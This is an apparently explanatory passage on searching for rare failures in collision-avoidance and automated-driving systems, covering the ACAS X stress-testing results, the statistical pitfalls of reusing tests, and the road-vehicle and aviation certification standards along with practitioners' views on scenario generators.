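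The researchers' search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random testing with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ACAS X fails, because the researchers started the encounters from positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for actions that would cause it. A later version of ACAS X had only about 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters in the first set in the table above.

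In one kind of two-aircraft failure, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an advisory. By then, the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft, so climbing brought them together. The most useful finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction about their climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

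Lee and colleagues also compared the systems directly by running two simulators with the same random seeds and rewarding the search when only one system failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. The 28 paths came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Because several paths from one start are not independent evidence, 10 against 22 is the fairer comparison. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 20.

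Which failure counts as most likely depends on the encounter model. The researchers think sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive a traffic alert beforehand and the simulation left out the alert's effect on them. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the search could not find failures that noise causes.

The densities are hard to compare between paths of different lengths because each extra step multiplies the density by another factor, whose size depends on the units. For example, measuring climb rate in metres per second instead of feet per second raises a path's density relative to that of a path 12 steps shorter by a factor of more than a million. The ranking is most trustworthy for paths of equal length.

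Testers can use a genetic algorithm for the same goal. Corso and colleagues describe an objective that combines danger with the probability of the disturbance, using a weight the tester chooses. This objective makes the failures more relevant but still doesn't provide a failure rate. Katz and colleagues report that researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

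### From a search to field data

No one method can both find rare faults efficiently and measure how often the system fails, so a sensible team uses several in turn:

1. Search for failures while the design can still change, and check that they are valid.
2. Fix the causes, rerun the failing tests, and run new searches on the repaired version.
3. Freeze the version and estimate its failure rate from fresh random tests or an importance sample.
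4. Compare the assumptions behind that estimate with what happens in the field, and start again if they were wrong.

The new searches in step 2 are necessary because a fix can move a failure instead of removing it. Katz and colleagues report that any change to TCAS's hand-written rules could affect collision risk in ways that were hard to predict, so even small changes needed extensive analysis.

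The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulation and adjustments to the system. In two major sets of development flights, ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if all 279 had been random samples of real traffic and had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1.1%, far too high to support a safety claim. The flights had other purposes, such as checking the simulation tools and collecting pilots' opinions of the alerts. A nine-month trial in ordinary operation then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed further adjustment.

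Field data rarely measure the worst outcome directly. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours, or roughly one every nine years. Engineers therefore monitor more frequent events. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X advises a manoeuvre, it broadcasts the advice and information about the other aircraft, and regulators and researchers collect these messages to look for deficiencies.

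Testers can also use such records to correct a test distribution. If vehicles meet the situation in the earlier example once in 2,000 trips instead of once in 10,000, its contribution rises from 8.5 to 42.5 failures per 100,000 trips, even though the system has not changed.

### The danger of tuning a system to its tests

Once developers have used a set of tests to improve a system, passing those tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the developers may have fixed only the exact cases the search found rather than the general cause of the failures.

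Random tests lose their value in the same way if a team reuses them. Suppose a version with a true failure rate of 2% takes 200 random tests. It passes all of them with a probability of 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. Now suppose the team tries 20 versions, all equally bad, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one passes everything is

1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁰ ≈ 30%.

The team would then apply the 3/n rule to the winner and conclude that its failure rate is below 1.5%, but the chance of error would be 30%, not the 5% the rule allows for. To avoid this, the team can keep a separate set of tests hidden from the developers, use it once on the frozen version, and draw a new set if that version fails and needs changes.

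Fixing every failure that a search finds can also make the system worse. Suppose the developers eliminate the failures in the situation that occurs once in 10,000 trips, but the change causes one new failure in every 10,000 other trips. The total rises from 8.5 to about 10 failures in 100,000 trips, while the search results look better. Lee and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for ACAS X, which could intervene earlier in case another aircraft made a sudden manoeuvre but would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues warn that such alerts can make pilots trust the system less. Developers should therefore rerun the random tests as well as the failing ones, and count false alarms as well as collisions.

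### What the rules for road vehicles require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the driving system's performance after sale, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

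These requirements allow generated tests but make it hard to rely on them alone. A search could find a situation where the system fails and a competent driver would not, but the manufacturer would still need representative tests and a convincing human benchmark to show that the system matches a competent driver overall.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical texts under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle built in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. The secretary of the responsible working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM gave an entry date about a month after adoption, but the secretary is the stronger source, and on his timetable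 the rules were not yet in force in October 2026. China is also drafting mandatory national standards based on the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They cover Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person within their operational design domain.

Some earlier rules were narrower. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping and includes a model of a competent driver for judging which collisions are preventable. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 set out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 text requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to show that their simulation tools are credible for that use.

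Industry standards give more guidance on how to organise the tests. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises the standard's approach, which sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Verification deals with known hazardous scenarios, while validation has to provide evidence about unknown ones.

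A genetic algorithm fits this scheme well because it can turn an unknown hazard into a known one, but it cannot show how many unknown hazards remain, which the argument about remaining risk depends on. ISO 21448 also requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness. A list of 500 crashes does not meet that requirement until engineers work out what the crashes have in common.

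Hodge and colleagues try to automate part of that work. In their framework, one language model writes scenarios, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. A clustering program then groups the results to help identify triggering conditions, and the records become evidence for the safety case. They also discuss PAS 8800, a companion specification for AI in road vehicles. They say it requires artificially generated edge cases but does not specify how to produce them or how to measure whether they are sufficient.

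ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving. It focuses on reasonably foreseeable and preventable hazards, so a team must justify its scenario ranges and its criteria for judging a collision avoidable. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a complete safety case but does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. A team may use a genetic algorithm to generate tests, but must argue why the results support its safety claim.

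### What aviation requires

Aviation standards for collision avoidance are more specific. Manufacturers, regulators, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions agree on minimum performance standards, which set out the required performance and the tests for it. For ACAS X, these standards also contain the decision logic as computer code. During development, the design team regularly presented safety and alert rates from its simulations to the standards committees, and other groups often evaluated the system independently.

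The standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A. An FAA order, TSO-C219, tells manufacturers how to build equipment that complies with it. They then need approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes matching requirements so that aircraft from different countries can coordinate their manoeuvres.

This process worked for ACAS X partly because everyone could examine the same fixed tables and use accepted measures such as the risk ratio. The process is less settled for learned systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for some machine learning applications in 2024, but Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifying systems with neural networks would require new regulatory processes. They suggest that regulators can draw on their experience with ACAS X, whose optimised tables were already harder to inspect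 than TCAS's written rules.

### What one car maker thinks of generated tests

Practitioners are interested in these methods but have trouble fitting them into their work. Song and colleagues presented 17 research methods for testing end-to-end driving systems to practitioners at the car maker they worked with. The company already used techniques similar to subset simulation, which estimates the probability of rare failures, but the practitioners said that such methods work poorly when a scenario has many parameters.

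They found EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that temporarily fixes the less important parameters, very useful for managing their growing collection of scenarios. They also liked CCTest, which calculates the hardest situations a vehicle can still handle within its physical limits. Differences between versions of a system show up most clearly near that boundary.

AutoFuzz, one of the generators in the scenoRITA comparison, seemed promising but was hard to adopt. A genetic algorithm has to modify scenarios and simulate the results in large numbers, but many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely change, and its infrastructure did not yet support arbitrary simulation on a large scale.

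The practitioners repeatedly raised concerns about realism. They questioned two reinforcement learning methods that looked only for broken requirements, such as speeding, because the scenarios might be implausible. They also doubted that changes to individual pixels represented anything a real camera would capture. But they took a test with patterned clothing seriously because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians.

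These opinions come from workshops at one company, where practitioners judged summaries of methods they mostly had not tried. The obstacles they describe are still credible because they concern the practitioners' own tools and data. The practitioners also asked for a common framework for comparing methods, which would help with the conflicting results that different simulators and budgets produce.

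The researchers found no settled way to define coverage targets or relate them to safety. Two of the company staff's questions also bear directly on safety cases: how to show that simulators are credible (rated 4.2 on the five-point scale) and how to reuse safety evidence when the software changes frequently (rated 3.8). A failing test remains useful after an update because engineers can run it again, but a failure rate describes only the version they measured. A company that updates its software every month and needs three million random tests for each version has to simulate about 100,000 tests a day, or show that an update cannot have affected most of the earlier results.
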